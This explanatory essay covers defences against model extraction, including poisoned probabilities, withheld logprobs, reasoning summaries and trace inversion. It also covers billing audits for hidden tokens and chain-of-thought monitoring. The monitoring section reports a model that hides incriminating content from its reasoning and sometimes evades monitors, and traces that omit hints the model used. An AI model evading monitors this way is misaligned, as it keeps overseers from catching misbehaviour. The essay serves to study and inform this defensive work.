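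Carefully chosen errors damage a copy more than random ones. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) presents a method for image classifiers in which the provider picks the error that most disrupts the training of the copy, called the student. Training moves the student's parameters in a direction called the gradient. When the student learns from probabilities, the gradient is a weighted sum with one term per class, and the returned probabilities are the weights, so the provider can change the gradient's direction by altering them.

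Let $y$ be the true probabilities, $\tilde y$ the ones the provider returns, and $G$ a matrix whose rows are the directions for each class. The provider looks for

$$\max_{\tilde y} \left\| \frac{G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y}{\|G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y\|_2} - \frac{G^{\mathsf T} y}{\|G^{\mathsf T} y\|_2} \right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde y - y\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

where $\tilde y$ must also be a valid set of probabilities. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the angle between the two gradients. The limit $\epsilon$ caps the total change to the probabilities, which can never exceed 2. A stricter variant adds an accuracy constraint, under which the most probable class has to stay the same:

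$$\arg\max_k \tilde y_k = \arg\max_k y_k$$

The provider cannot see the student, so it computes $G$ on a stand-in model. Orekondy and colleagues got their best results from a stand-in with random, untrained weights. The method finds the class that would turn the gradient furthest and shifts some of the probability to it. In the sofa example, moving a quarter of the probability to "river" gives the fourth row of the table, with a total change of 0.5. "Sofa" still comes first. A large enough shift would put "river" first, and the less certain the model was, the smaller that shift would need to be.

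In a test on small photographs, the poisoned gradient deviated from the true one by about 25 degrees on average at the settings that kept the teacher reasonably accurate. That slows the student's learning without reversing it. The gradient pointed the wrong way only at the maximum distortion, where it deviated by about 115 degrees on average and the returned probabilities were useless to customers too.

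The reported trade-off was still good. On handwritten digits, the accuracy of a student trained on 50,000 answers fell from 99.1 to 69.8 per cent, while the teacher's fell by less than one point. On photographs of 200 bird species, the student's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 41.9 per cent and the teacher's fell by two points.

Orekondy and colleagues also found the simplest countermeasure, which is to ignore the probabilities and train the student on the most probable class. This restored almost all of the student's accuracy against the strict variant, which never changes that class. Against the looser variant, the student's accuracy stayed nine points lower.

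Later attackers tried to undo the poisoning. In *D-DAE*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to reconstruct the original probabilities from the altered ones. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) built a stronger attack on a similar idea. An attacker who knows the defence can compute which original probabilities would have led to the altered ones, and average them. *ModelGuard* compares several defences on a classifier for 256 kinds of object. All the defences in this table keep the most probable class unchanged.

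| What the provider returns | Student's accuracy, passive attacker | Student's accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Rounded probabilities | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| Prediction poisoning | 66.2% | 82.8% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 75.2% |
| Label only | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Prediction poisoning looks like the best of these defences against a passive attacker but is the worst against an adaptive one. The 82.8 per cent figure somewhat overstates what an attacker could achieve in practice, because the researchers narrowed the search using the true probabilities, which a real attacker would not have. But another attack, D-DAE, reached 80.2 per cent against the same defence. The stronger attack also defeated adaptive misinformation, a method from *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) that gives wrong predictions mainly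 for unusual inputs.

Tang and colleagues' ModelGuard-S resisted copying better because it discards information. It replaces many different sets of probabilities with the same one, so the attacker cannot tell which of them the model produced. This is close to returning only the label, though customers can still make some use of the probabilities. Neither defence had much effect on a task with only ten classes, where the student still reached at least 85 per cent, compared with 88 per cent with no defence.

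These experiments all used image classifiers with at most 256 classes. The original form of prediction poisoning also needs a separate gradient computation for each class, which is impractical for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, reduced the extra work to roughly three runs of the stand-in model, regardless of the number of classes. That solves the computational problem, but a language model's customers mostly want text, and an attacker can ignore the probabilities here too.

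### Returning none

Commercial providers increasingly withhold token probabilities altogether, at least for their reasoning models. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, warns that the available settings vary, "particularly for newer reasoning models". An older model, GPT-4.1 nano, accepts requests for the 20 most probable tokens, according to the OpenAI forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* For the GPT-5 series, another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs (log probabilities). A developer in a third thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could still get them from those two models in January 2026 by switching reasoning off, but not when the model had to answer in a fixed data format.

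Google has offered logprobs inconsistently. In July 2025 it announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. A customer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature later stopped working for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Another customer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 3.6 Flash did not return logprobs either, although the older 2.5 Flash still did. Google has also limited how often customers can use the feature. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reported reaching the daily limit after three requests.

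Preventing extraction would be an obvious motive for withholding or altering token probabilities, but it may not be the only one. For a reasoning model, the probability of the final answer is a weak indicator of the model's confidence, because the model has usually arrived at that answer in its reasoning trace.

Withholding probabilities most directly affects customers who use a model for classification. A company that sorts complaints can accept the labels that the model gives with 98 per cent probability and send the doubtful ones to an employee. The developer in the GPT-5.1 thread wanted logprobs for this, and another, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, asked for a substitute. Customers can instead ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, but estimating a true probability of 90 per cent to within three points this way takes about 100 requests instead of one. Tang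 and colleagues measured a related loss in image classifiers, whose confidence values help customers detect inputs that belong to none of the known classes. With labels alone, detection by this method was no better than chance.

Researchers also use token probabilities to check calibration, meaning whether answers that a model gives with 80 per cent probability are right 80 per cent of the time. Some tests score a model by the probability it assigns to each of several given answers, which a sampled answer does not reveal. Finlayson and colleagues point out that probabilities also allow auditing. The subspace that contains a model's outputs is different for every model, so an outsider with enough probabilities could check which model a service is really running, or notice an unannounced update. They suggest that providers keep this leak as a feature. Customers of transfer stations could use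 it to check which model they are getting.

Extractors lose less, because the usual method of distillation never needed the probabilities. Let $p_T(v)$ be the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $p_S(v)$ the student's. If the teacher picks its tokens according to its own probabilities, then the student's average loss on the teacher's text is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_T}\left[-\log p_S(v)\right] = -\sum_v p_T(v) \log p_S(v)$$

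The right-hand side is the loss for a student that trains on the full probabilities. Text therefore trains the student towards the same target, but with more random variation, so the student needs more examples. How many more depends on the task. When Orekondy and colleagues trained students only on labels from undefended classifiers, accuracy fell by 0.2 points with ten classes and by up to 23.4 points with 200 bird species. A language model chooses among far more tokens than that, but a single long answer also supplies thousands of tokens to train on. The 1,000 examples used to train s1 were plain text, and the extraction campaigns of 2026 also sought plain text.

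Text can also contain the kind of graded information that a provider hoped to withhold. In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained students to grade answers the way GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models do, without using token probabilities. They had the teacher score each answer, then turned the scores into comparisons and rankings without further requests. An answer scored 7, for instance, should beat one scored 4. These derived comparisons agreed with the teacher's direct ones about 89 per cent of the time. With budgets of roughly 300 to 2,000 requests, the best students reached 73 per cent accuracy on scores and 87 per cent on comparisons between two answers. A provider could prevent this only by refusing to let its model grade anything, which is one of the services customers pay for.

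## Showing a summary instead of the full reasoning

Extractors most want the reasoning trace, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now hide. Their customers get the answer and usually a reasoning summary, which a model writes from the trace.

Suppose a customer asks why a program bills some people twice. In its reasoning trace, the model might first check whether the payment library is at fault and find nothing wrong in the code. It might then find that all the duplicates occur around midnight, and finally find a time-zone error in the scheduler. The summary might be one sentence: "I traced the duplicates to a time-zone error in the scheduler and corrected it." Most customers need no more than that. For a student model trained on it, the summary gives the cause of the error but no example of rejecting a wrong explanation and finding a better one.

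### How the traces disappeared

When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed ChatGPT users only a summary of the reasoning. API customers saw none of it, although they paid for the hidden tokens. In its launch post, OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason, along with user experience and being able to monitor the reasoning for misbehaviour. Monitoring works best if the company doesn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show users the unpolished text that resulted. It acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

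Its competitors were more open at first. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking showed its reasoning from December 2024, which made it possible to collect the 1,000 traces used to train s1. DeepSeek's R1 returned the full trace through its API from January 2025. Anthropic did the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, arguing that visible reasoning helps users judge an answer and helps researchers look for deception. But it called the feature a research preview and warned that people could study the reasoning to find ways around the model's safeguards.

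Google and Anthropic switched to summaries in May 2025. Google had been showing Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning in AI Studio, its web tool for developers. Google presented the summaries as a clearer format, with headings and key details. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks fear of distillation was the more likely reason. Anthropic had a smaller model condense Claude 4's longer traces, and said only about 5 per cent were long enough to need it. Customers who wanted the raw text could ask its sales team. Anthropic said in its documentation that the summaries were meant to prevent misuse.

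| Date | Model | Reasoning that customers received |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | None through the API; a summary in ChatGPT |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Full trace |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Full trace |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Full trace |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Summary, for verified API customers |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | Summary |
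| May 2025 | Claude 4 | Summary of long traces |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini | Summary, sometimes empty |

OpenAI moved the other way, from showing no reasoning in its API to showing a summary, so by mid-2025 all three companies offered much the same thing. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) still describes a short summary with the final answer as the usual output of commercial APIs. Anyone can see the full traces of an open model such as R1 by running it.

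The companies now say more directly that they hide reasoning to prevent copying. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) defines protected reasoning as "the model's internal record for working through a task". The company says that extracting this record can reveal information the model left out of its answer and help others reproduce the model's capabilities. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also present copying as a safety problem. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that copied models come close to the capabilities of the most advanced models without comparable safeguards, which could lead to serious harm in biology and cybersecurity.

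A provider might hide reasoning traces even if nobody used them to train a copy of its model, because a trace may contain a company's confidential instructions to the model or private data from the conversation. A trace can also contain dangerous information even when the model refuses the request in its visible answer, according to a research abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*.

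The API still reveals the length of the hidden reasoning trace, because customers pay for those tokens. Zhang and colleagues used the billing figures for GPT-5.4 mini to compare the lengths of its summaries and traces. The median summary had about 592 tokens, and traces were typically 4.2 times as long, which suggests a typical trace of roughly 2,500 tokens.

### What the full trace is worth to a student

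To measure the value of the full reasoning trace, Anthropic took a pretrained Claude model, which could predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant, and trained it on the output of a finished model, Claude Opus 4.8. The student model scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, when trained with Opus's full reasoning, and 71.8 per cent when trained with summaries instead.

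The difference of 8.6 points corresponds to 43 of the 500 problems. Put another way, the student trained on summaries failed 44 per cent more often, on 28.2 per cent of the problems instead of 19.6. Luck in the choice of problems is an unlikely explanation. If each problem is an independent trial, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.804 \times 0.196 + 0.718 \times 0.282}{500}} \approx 0.027$$

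or 2.7 points, and the observed gap is more than three times that. This calculation does not cover the variation between training runs, since the same model trained twice on the same data can come out slightly different.

The result shows that hiding the trace can make a copy noticeably worse at a task that extractors care about. A student can still do very well without the trace, since the one trained on summaries reached about nine tenths of the higher score. To measure how much the summaries helped, one would also need the score of the same student trained on Opus's final outputs without any reasoning. The summaries would have added almost nothing if that student scored 70 per cent, but a great deal if it scored 40.

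Extractors might see a larger or smaller gap. They don't have a pretrained Claude model, and a student built from another company's model may already have learned to reason from other data and so gain less from the traces. The experiment also compares only one kind of summary with the full text. A full trace contains several times as many tokens, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of text rather than from steps the summary leaves out. An extractor could make up for having less text per response by using more prompts.

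OpenAI made a similar comparison in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). It trained students on programming and defensive security work, first by fine-tuning and then with a small amount of reinforcement learning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students given the exact traces did better than those given high-level summaries. OpenAI is concerned that these skills are dual-use, because a model that learns to find weaknesses in software in order to fix them can also find them for an attacker.

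The reinforcement learning makes OpenAI's comparison more realistic, because developers rarely stop after fine-tuning. It's also the part of the two companies' case most open to dispute. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that students trained on easily available API data could improve as much as students trained on full hidden traces. The results need not contradict each other, because a gap that remains after a little reinforcement learning may close with much more training of that kind.

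Both companies sell models whose traces they hide, so they have an interest in showing that hiding them works. But they are among the few who can run the experiment, because outsiders don't have a frontier model's full traces to compare with its summaries.

### Rebuilding the missing text

Both experiments trained the student model directly on the summaries. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a separate model to expand summaries back into long reasoning traces, a method they call trace inversion.

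The method relies on open models showing their reasoning. The researchers took traces from an open model and had another model shorten them into summaries like those of a commercial API. This gave them thousands of pairs of summaries and full traces. They then trained an inversion model to write the full trace from the question, answer and summary. They applied it to the answers and summaries of a commercial model whose traces they had never seen, and trained a student model on the traces it generated.

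The commercial teacher was GPT-5.4 mini. Collecting its answers to 10,000 questions cost $173, or less than two cents per question, and neither the inversion nor the student's training needed further requests. The students were two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The inversion model in this comparison was trained on R1's traces. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

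| The student's training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Traces rebuilt from answers | 71.8 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 16.6 |
| Traces rebuilt from answers and summaries | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
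| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Qwen scored 68.4 per cent on MATH500 after training on the answers alone and 76.0 per cent after training on rebuilt traces. Training on rebuilt traces also raised scores in the other comparisons with answers alone, and it quadrupled Llama's score on MATH500.

Those gains overstate what the students learned, because they are measured against students trained on the answers alone, which did worse than the original models. Qwen's gain on MATH500 was 7.6 points by that measure, but only 4.8 points over the original model. The Qwen student also still scored far below its teacher, which got 91.4 per cent on MATH500 and 85.1 on JEEBench.

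The last row raises a more serious doubt, because a student trained directly on R1's traces, which are free for anyone to use, did about as well as one trained on the rebuilt traces. The rebuilt traces gave better results in one column, equal results in another and worse results in both Llama columns. An extractor with access to R1 would have gained little by copying GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that R1 was already a good teacher, since it is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests.

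A repeat of the experiment used a much weaker open model, a version of R1 distilled down to 1.5 billion parameters, as the source of example traces. This is closer to the position of someone copying a frontier model that no open model can match. With the rebuilt traces, Qwen scored 73.2 per cent on MATH500 and 31.6 on JEEBench, compared with 63.2 and 19.7 with the weak model's own traces. Llama gained 5.5 points on JEEBench but nothing on MATH500. A model too weak to be a good teacher can therefore still provide examples of how a summary relates to a trace, while the stronger model supplies the correct answers.

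Zhang and colleagues also raised Qwen's score on MATH500 from 67.0 to 80.8 per cent by increasing the number of questions from 5,000 to 15,000. The score with 5,000 was still below the original model's. With 10,000 questions, Qwen scored 77.6 in this series and 76.0 in the main experiment, so a difference of one or two points between methods doesn't mean much.

### Useful without being faithful

In one published example, the problem is to find the number that makes two vectors parallel. GPT-5.4 mini's summary lists the steps of computing each vector, then setting up and solving a proportion, but includes no calculations or result. The answer gives the full calculation in a few lines. From the summary and answer, the inversion model generated a long monologue containing a worked solution, an alternative, a check for a missed case and a conclusion that the solution is correct.

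Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5.4 mini had any such doubts. The inversion model had no record of them, so it supplied doubts of the kind it had seen in R1's traces. If $x$ is the question, $t$ the real trace, $b$ the summary, $y$ the answer and $\hat t$ the rebuilt trace, then

$$I(t;\hat t \mid x) \le I(t;\, b, y \mid x)$$

where $I$ measures how much information one text carries about another. A rebuilt trace can hold no more information about the real one than the summary and answer do. Whatever the summary left out is lost unless the answer also reveals it.

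But this limit only matters to someone who wants to know the teacher's actual reasoning. An extractor wants a student that solves problems, and any sound reasoning from the question to the right answer can help train one. The inversion model fills the gaps with reasoning patterns it learned elsewhere, and the known answer guides the reconstruction.

To compare rebuilt traces with real ones, Zhang and colleagues also used R1 as the teacher and treated its traces as hidden. When the weak model supplied the examples, the rebuilt traces averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 6,100 for the real ones. Their word overlap with the real traces was 53 on a scale from 0 to 100. That is a modest resemblance, since an untrained model told only to write out the reasoning reached 35, presumably because texts about the same problem share much of their vocabulary.

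The students learned a good deal from these imperfect copies. Qwen scored 71.8 per cent on MATH500 after training on the rebuilt traces and 72.2 after training on the real ones. On JEEBench, which leaves more room for improvement, the real traces raised Qwen's score from 28.3 to 43.7 per cent. The rebuilt ones produced about half that gain, raising it to 36.3.

Rebuilt traces sometimes trained students better than the originals did. An inversion model that had learned from R1's traces on other questions rebuilt traces from R1's answers alone. Training on these brought Qwen to 74.1 per cent on MATH500 and Llama to 62.0, compared with 72.2 and 59.6 for the real traces. The researchers attribute this to dead ends in the real traces, whereas an inversion model that already knows the answer writes a more direct solution. The result shows that a student doesn't need an exact record of how the teacher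 thought. Hiding the reasoning may still help as a defence, because an extractor would not normally have the teacher's own traces to train an inversion model on.

DeepSeek used the same idea with fewer steps in the campaign that Anthropic reported in February. It had Claude write out reasoning for finished answers, so Claude in effect served as the inversion model. Good reasoning was useful as training data whether or not Claude had originally reached the answer that way.

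### What the summary gives away

Comparing traces rebuilt with and without summaries gives an estimate of how much the summaries help an extractor. For GPT-5.4 mini, the summaries added 4.2 points to Qwen's score on MATH500 and 2.1 on JEEBench, and they added 5.2 and 3.3 points to Llama's scores on the same benchmarks. When R1 was the teacher and the weak model supplied the examples, the summaries added between 5 and 8 points in each of the same four comparisons.

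This is hard to avoid, because a summary is useful when it tells the reader something about the reasoning that the answer doesn't, such as the method, an assumption or a rejected alternative. An inversion model can use the same details to choose between possible routes to the answer. Vaguer summaries help the extractor less, but they also explain less to the customer. The summary in the vector example was already so vague that a customer would learn more from the answer.

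Removing the summary would not stop trace inversion either, because the answer often contains much of the reasoning. Customers expect to see the working in mathematics, and programmers expect comments and an explanation of what the model changed. A provider could return only the result, but many customers would consider that a worse answer.

A summary is nevertheless poor training material in its raw form. Qwen's score on MATH500 fell from 71.2 to 19.8 per cent after it trained on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. A student that imitates such text may learn to write that it will compute something and then skip the computation. The students in Anthropic's experiment did far better with summaries, so the damage must depend on the summaries, the student or the task. Some of the damage may come from formatting. After training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone, Qwen solved only 0.8 per cent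 of the programming tasks in LiveCodeBench, down from 28.9. It seems more likely that Qwen learned to format its answers in a way the test could not parse than that it lost the ability to program.

### What remains in the summary's favour

Summaries do stop the simplest kind of copying. Any customer can train a model directly on full traces, whereas trace inversion requires a second model, example traces from another source and the skill to combine them. A large AI developer has all of these, but a small group that wants a cheap copy may not, and hiding the trace is a real obstacle for such a group.

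The evidence that rebuilt traces can replace real ones also comes mostly from mathematics and science questions, which have short, definite answers. Rebuilt traces brought no improvement in programming. Qwen scored 28.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench with traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini, the same as without any training, and Llama dropped from 13.1 to 10.0. The test may not be sensitive, because R1's real traces raised Qwen's score by only about four points and lowered Llama's. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI found their gaps in programming, and coding agents are among the main targets of the extraction campaigns. An agent fixing a fault in a large project makes dozens of decisions about which files to read and which tests to run. A short summary and the corrected code leave much more of this process to guesswork than the solution to an equation does. Nobody has published a test of trace inversion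 on such work with a frontier model as the teacher.

A summary also lets the provider remove text for reasons unrelated to distillation. For example, it can leave out dangerous details that the model considered before refusing a request. Trace inversion can generate plausible replacements, but it cannot recover a password or confidential instruction that appeared only in the trace. Customers cannot see the removed text either, and O'Shei objects that they are paying for it and need it to notice when an agent goes wrong.

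The extractors' behaviour suggests that they value the real traces. Moonshot began with ordinary outputs and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had disrupted a coordinated campaign, active since at least early July, to obtain its models' protected reasoning. The operators tried to get the full text even though they could have collected summaries through the ordinary interface.

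## What users lose when reasoning is hidden

Anthropic promised defences that would not degrade "the experience for legitimate customers". Hiding the reasoning does not make the answers worse, because the model still writes and uses its full reasoning trace. According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's current API documentation, a different model writes the summary shown to customers, and the reasoning model never receives it. Customers who go without the summary as well start to see the answer sooner.

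When reasoning is hidden, customers find it hard to check why a model's work has got worse. In early 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stopped displaying its reasoning by default, and around the same time users noticed that its work was getting worse. One user analysed saved sessions and concluded that Claude was thinking much less. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied that the change affected only the display. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the decline to a lower default level of effort, an instruction to write less, and a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning from a session. The users were right about the decline, though hiding the reasoning had not caused it. They noticed that Claude had become forgetful but could not see that its earlier reasoning was missing.

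### Who reads the reasoning

Most people who use a chatbot probably want only the answer. Cherny explained the change in Claude Code by writing that "most people don't look at it". VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that very few users of the Gemini app read the reasoning. Neither gave a figure, and there appears to be no public survey or usage data.

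Such data would also partly reflect the default settings. Claude models since Opus 4.7 return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary. OpenAI and Google API customers also have to request summaries, according to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* and Google's API documentation.

Developers use the trace in other ways, as their reaction to Google's switch to summaries in May 2025 showed. The opening complaint in the Google forum thread *Massive Regression* drew 107 likes. Several developers had used Gemini's raw reasoning to find the part of a prompt that the model misunderstood and reword it. One had used it to check that Gemini followed a set of standing instructions in every response. Another had used it to find where the model was repeating itself without making progress, and so decide which parts of a long conversation to delete. Some had found that the trace could include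 a correction of the user that was left out of the more polite answer. People who didn't mind the change had little reason to post, so we can't tell from the thread how common these uses were.

The developer of the program that billed some customers twice might have forgotten to mention that the company's servers run in two time zones. In its full trace, the model might write that it will assume there is only one time zone. The one-sentence summary would report a corrected time-zone error but omit the assumption, and the developer might learn of it only when customers were double-billed again.

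Google's staff conceded in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging. Kilpatrick wrote that the value of raw reasoning was "clear" and that bringing it back in AI Studio was "something we can explore". He added that the API had returned no raw reasoning for some months, so the summaries were an improvement for API customers. In September 2026 Google's API documentation still offered summaries.

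Developers who run agents need the reasoning while the agent is working. One who replied to Cherny stops Claude when its reasoning goes wrong, and another runs software that interrupts the agent when certain words appear. But a third had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing, so some of these interruptions may be unnecessary.

Anthropic now offers a partial substitute. Some of its newer models can write a progress update before they use a tool, describing what they have found and what they will do next. The customer gets a summary of this update, usually a sentence or two. The models write fewer updates during long chains of tool use, when a person has the most to keep track of.

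### Audits and teaching

A company that uses an agent may later have to explain why it took some action. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching Claude Code's local logs for the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character encrypted signature with no text. Only Anthropic has the key, so McCanna warns customers not to promise anyone an audit trail of the reasoning. Customers can still record the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, which show what it did but not why. VentureBeat argues that hidden reasoning gives businesses a reason to choose open models such as DeepSeek-R1, though it names no company that has switched.

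Teachers may lose less. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that he might make many false starts when solving a new problem but then explain the solution in whatever way best helps his students. He doubts that most users can follow raw traces, noting that DeepSeek R1 produced 30 pages on a simple planning problem. A teacher who wants to show students the false starts can still get them from an open model.

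### Paying for hidden tokens

Customers pay for hidden reasoning at the same rate as for the answer. In an example from OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so 86 per cent of the output charge is for text the customer never receives. If the reasoning uses up the customer's token limit before the answer begins, the customer pays and gets no answer. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning whether it returns a summary or leaves the reasoning out.

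These charges are also hard to predict. The GDELT Project's *Behind The Scenes* examines 1.4 million requests that the project made to Gemini to catalogue news broadcasts. The correlation between input length and the number of reasoning tokens was 0.57, so input length accounted for only about a third of the variation.

A dishonest provider could therefore bill for more tokens than the model wrote, which *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls token inflation. There is no public evidence that any provider does this, but the sums could be large. One run of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning, used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) attributes more than 60 per cent of that cost to hidden reasoning. Overstating the hidden tokens by 30 per cent would have added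 more than $12,000 to the bill.

Wang and colleagues propose checking bills with a method called PALACE, which estimates the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer. A small language model learns to do this from example traces that the provider supplies. If the true length is $y$ and the estimate is $\hat y$, the model receives the reward

$$R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\hat y - y|}{y}\right)$$

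so an estimate of 800 tokens for a trace of 1,000 earns 0.8. An auditor can then flag bills that are far from the estimate. In one test, 63.81 per cent of the estimates were within 33 per cent of the true length. An overcharge of 20 per cent on a single request would be lost in errors of that size. The method works better on the total for many requests, where estimates that are too high partly cancel out those that are too low.

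*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead has the provider commit to a particular trace without revealing it. The provider converts each token into a fingerprint, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes a hash of each fingerprint. It then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and gives that one to an independent auditor. Later the auditor asks for a few randomly chosen fingerprints, along with the other hashes needed to recompute the final one. For a trace of 4,096 tokens, each fingerprint needs 12 of these. If the provider invents a fingerprint after the fact, the recomputed hash won't match the one the auditor holds.

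The provider could still pad the trace with meaningless text before committing to it, so CoIn also checks whether the sampled tokens fit the surrounding text and the answer. It detected up to 94.7 per cent of inflated traces, but only 40.1 per cent when a tenth of the tokens were false.

A provider that knows how these checks work can get past both. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inflated the token count by an average of 1,469 per cent without CoIn detecting it, which would raise a correct $100 charge to $1,569. CoIn tests whether text has a suitable meaning, and repeated pieces of genuine reasoning pass that test. PALACE depends on examples from the provider, and the researchers tampered with these to raise its estimates by 247 per cent.

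Even if customers could see the full trace, they could not be sure of the token count, because the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways ("sofa" could be one token or two). Hoque and colleagues inflated the count by 50.85 per cent against a third auditing method, which reads the whole trace.

Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable check needs evidence that the provider doesn't control. For instance, secure hardware could sign a record of the computation, or the provcould supply a cryptographic proof of it. Either could in principle confirm a bill without revealing the reasoning, so honest billing need not conflict with preventing distillation. But the researchers present these only as possibilities, and the cost of running them on a large commercial service is unknown.

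### Who can monitor the model

A provider that hides reasoning traces from customers can still read them itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring everything the model does inside the company, including its reasoning traces. OpenAI also monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools.

Hiding reasoning makes it harder for customers to monitor an agent independently. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring only a model's actions and outputs works far worse than monitoring its reasoning. Limited access to reasoning also affected which outside models the study included. OpenAI compared its own models with outside models that provide full traces, and the only Claude among them was 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released before it switched to summaries.

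OpenAI's main reply, which it also made for o1-preview, is that showing traces to customers would create pressure to make them presentable, and so less useful for monitoring. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on its models' reasoning. It also publishes the results of monitorability tests and has released test data and code so other developers can run the tests.

This is a good argument against showing raw traces to every customer, but a much weaker one against showing them to a few safety researchers, who would not expect polished text. Outsiders also cannot verify that a company leaves its hidden traces alone.

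Hiding the traces has also not kept them easy to monitor. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning in only 0.3 per cent of cases when traces were 10,000 characters long. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI told it to.

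### How much a trace reveals

Even without such pressure, a trace is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer. A reply to Cherny cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints and checked whether they mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Kambhampati also points to experiments in which models trained on false traces with correct answers learned to solve problems just as well as models trained on carefully selected traces.

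METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got a more encouraging result on harder tasks. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that when a model had to reason to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice that it had used the clue. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because a model can use a simple clue without writing anything down but may need several written steps to use a difficult one.

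Traces are therefore likely to be most informative in long, complicated tasks, such as those that companies give to agents. A developer looking for a fault can treat the trace as an unreliable clue and test it. An auditor takes a bigger risk by accepting the trace, or a summary of it, as the true reason for a decision.

### Access for some

Providers could give full traces to selected people, or give everyone something less than the full trace. Most of these compromises exist in some form:

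| Arrangement | Who benefits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Progress updates (Anthropic) | Customers who supervise agents | Short, and less frequent in long chains of tool use |
| Published monitorability results (OpenAI) | Researchers and the public | The provider tests its own models |
| Full traces for outside evaluators (OpenAI, for METR) | The public, through the evaluators' reports | The provider decides who gets access |
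| Full traces for selected customers (Anthropic, for Claude 4) | Developers and auditors at those companies | Customers could leak the traces |
| Developer mode with full traces (suggested by VentureBeat) | All developers | Extractors can register as developers |

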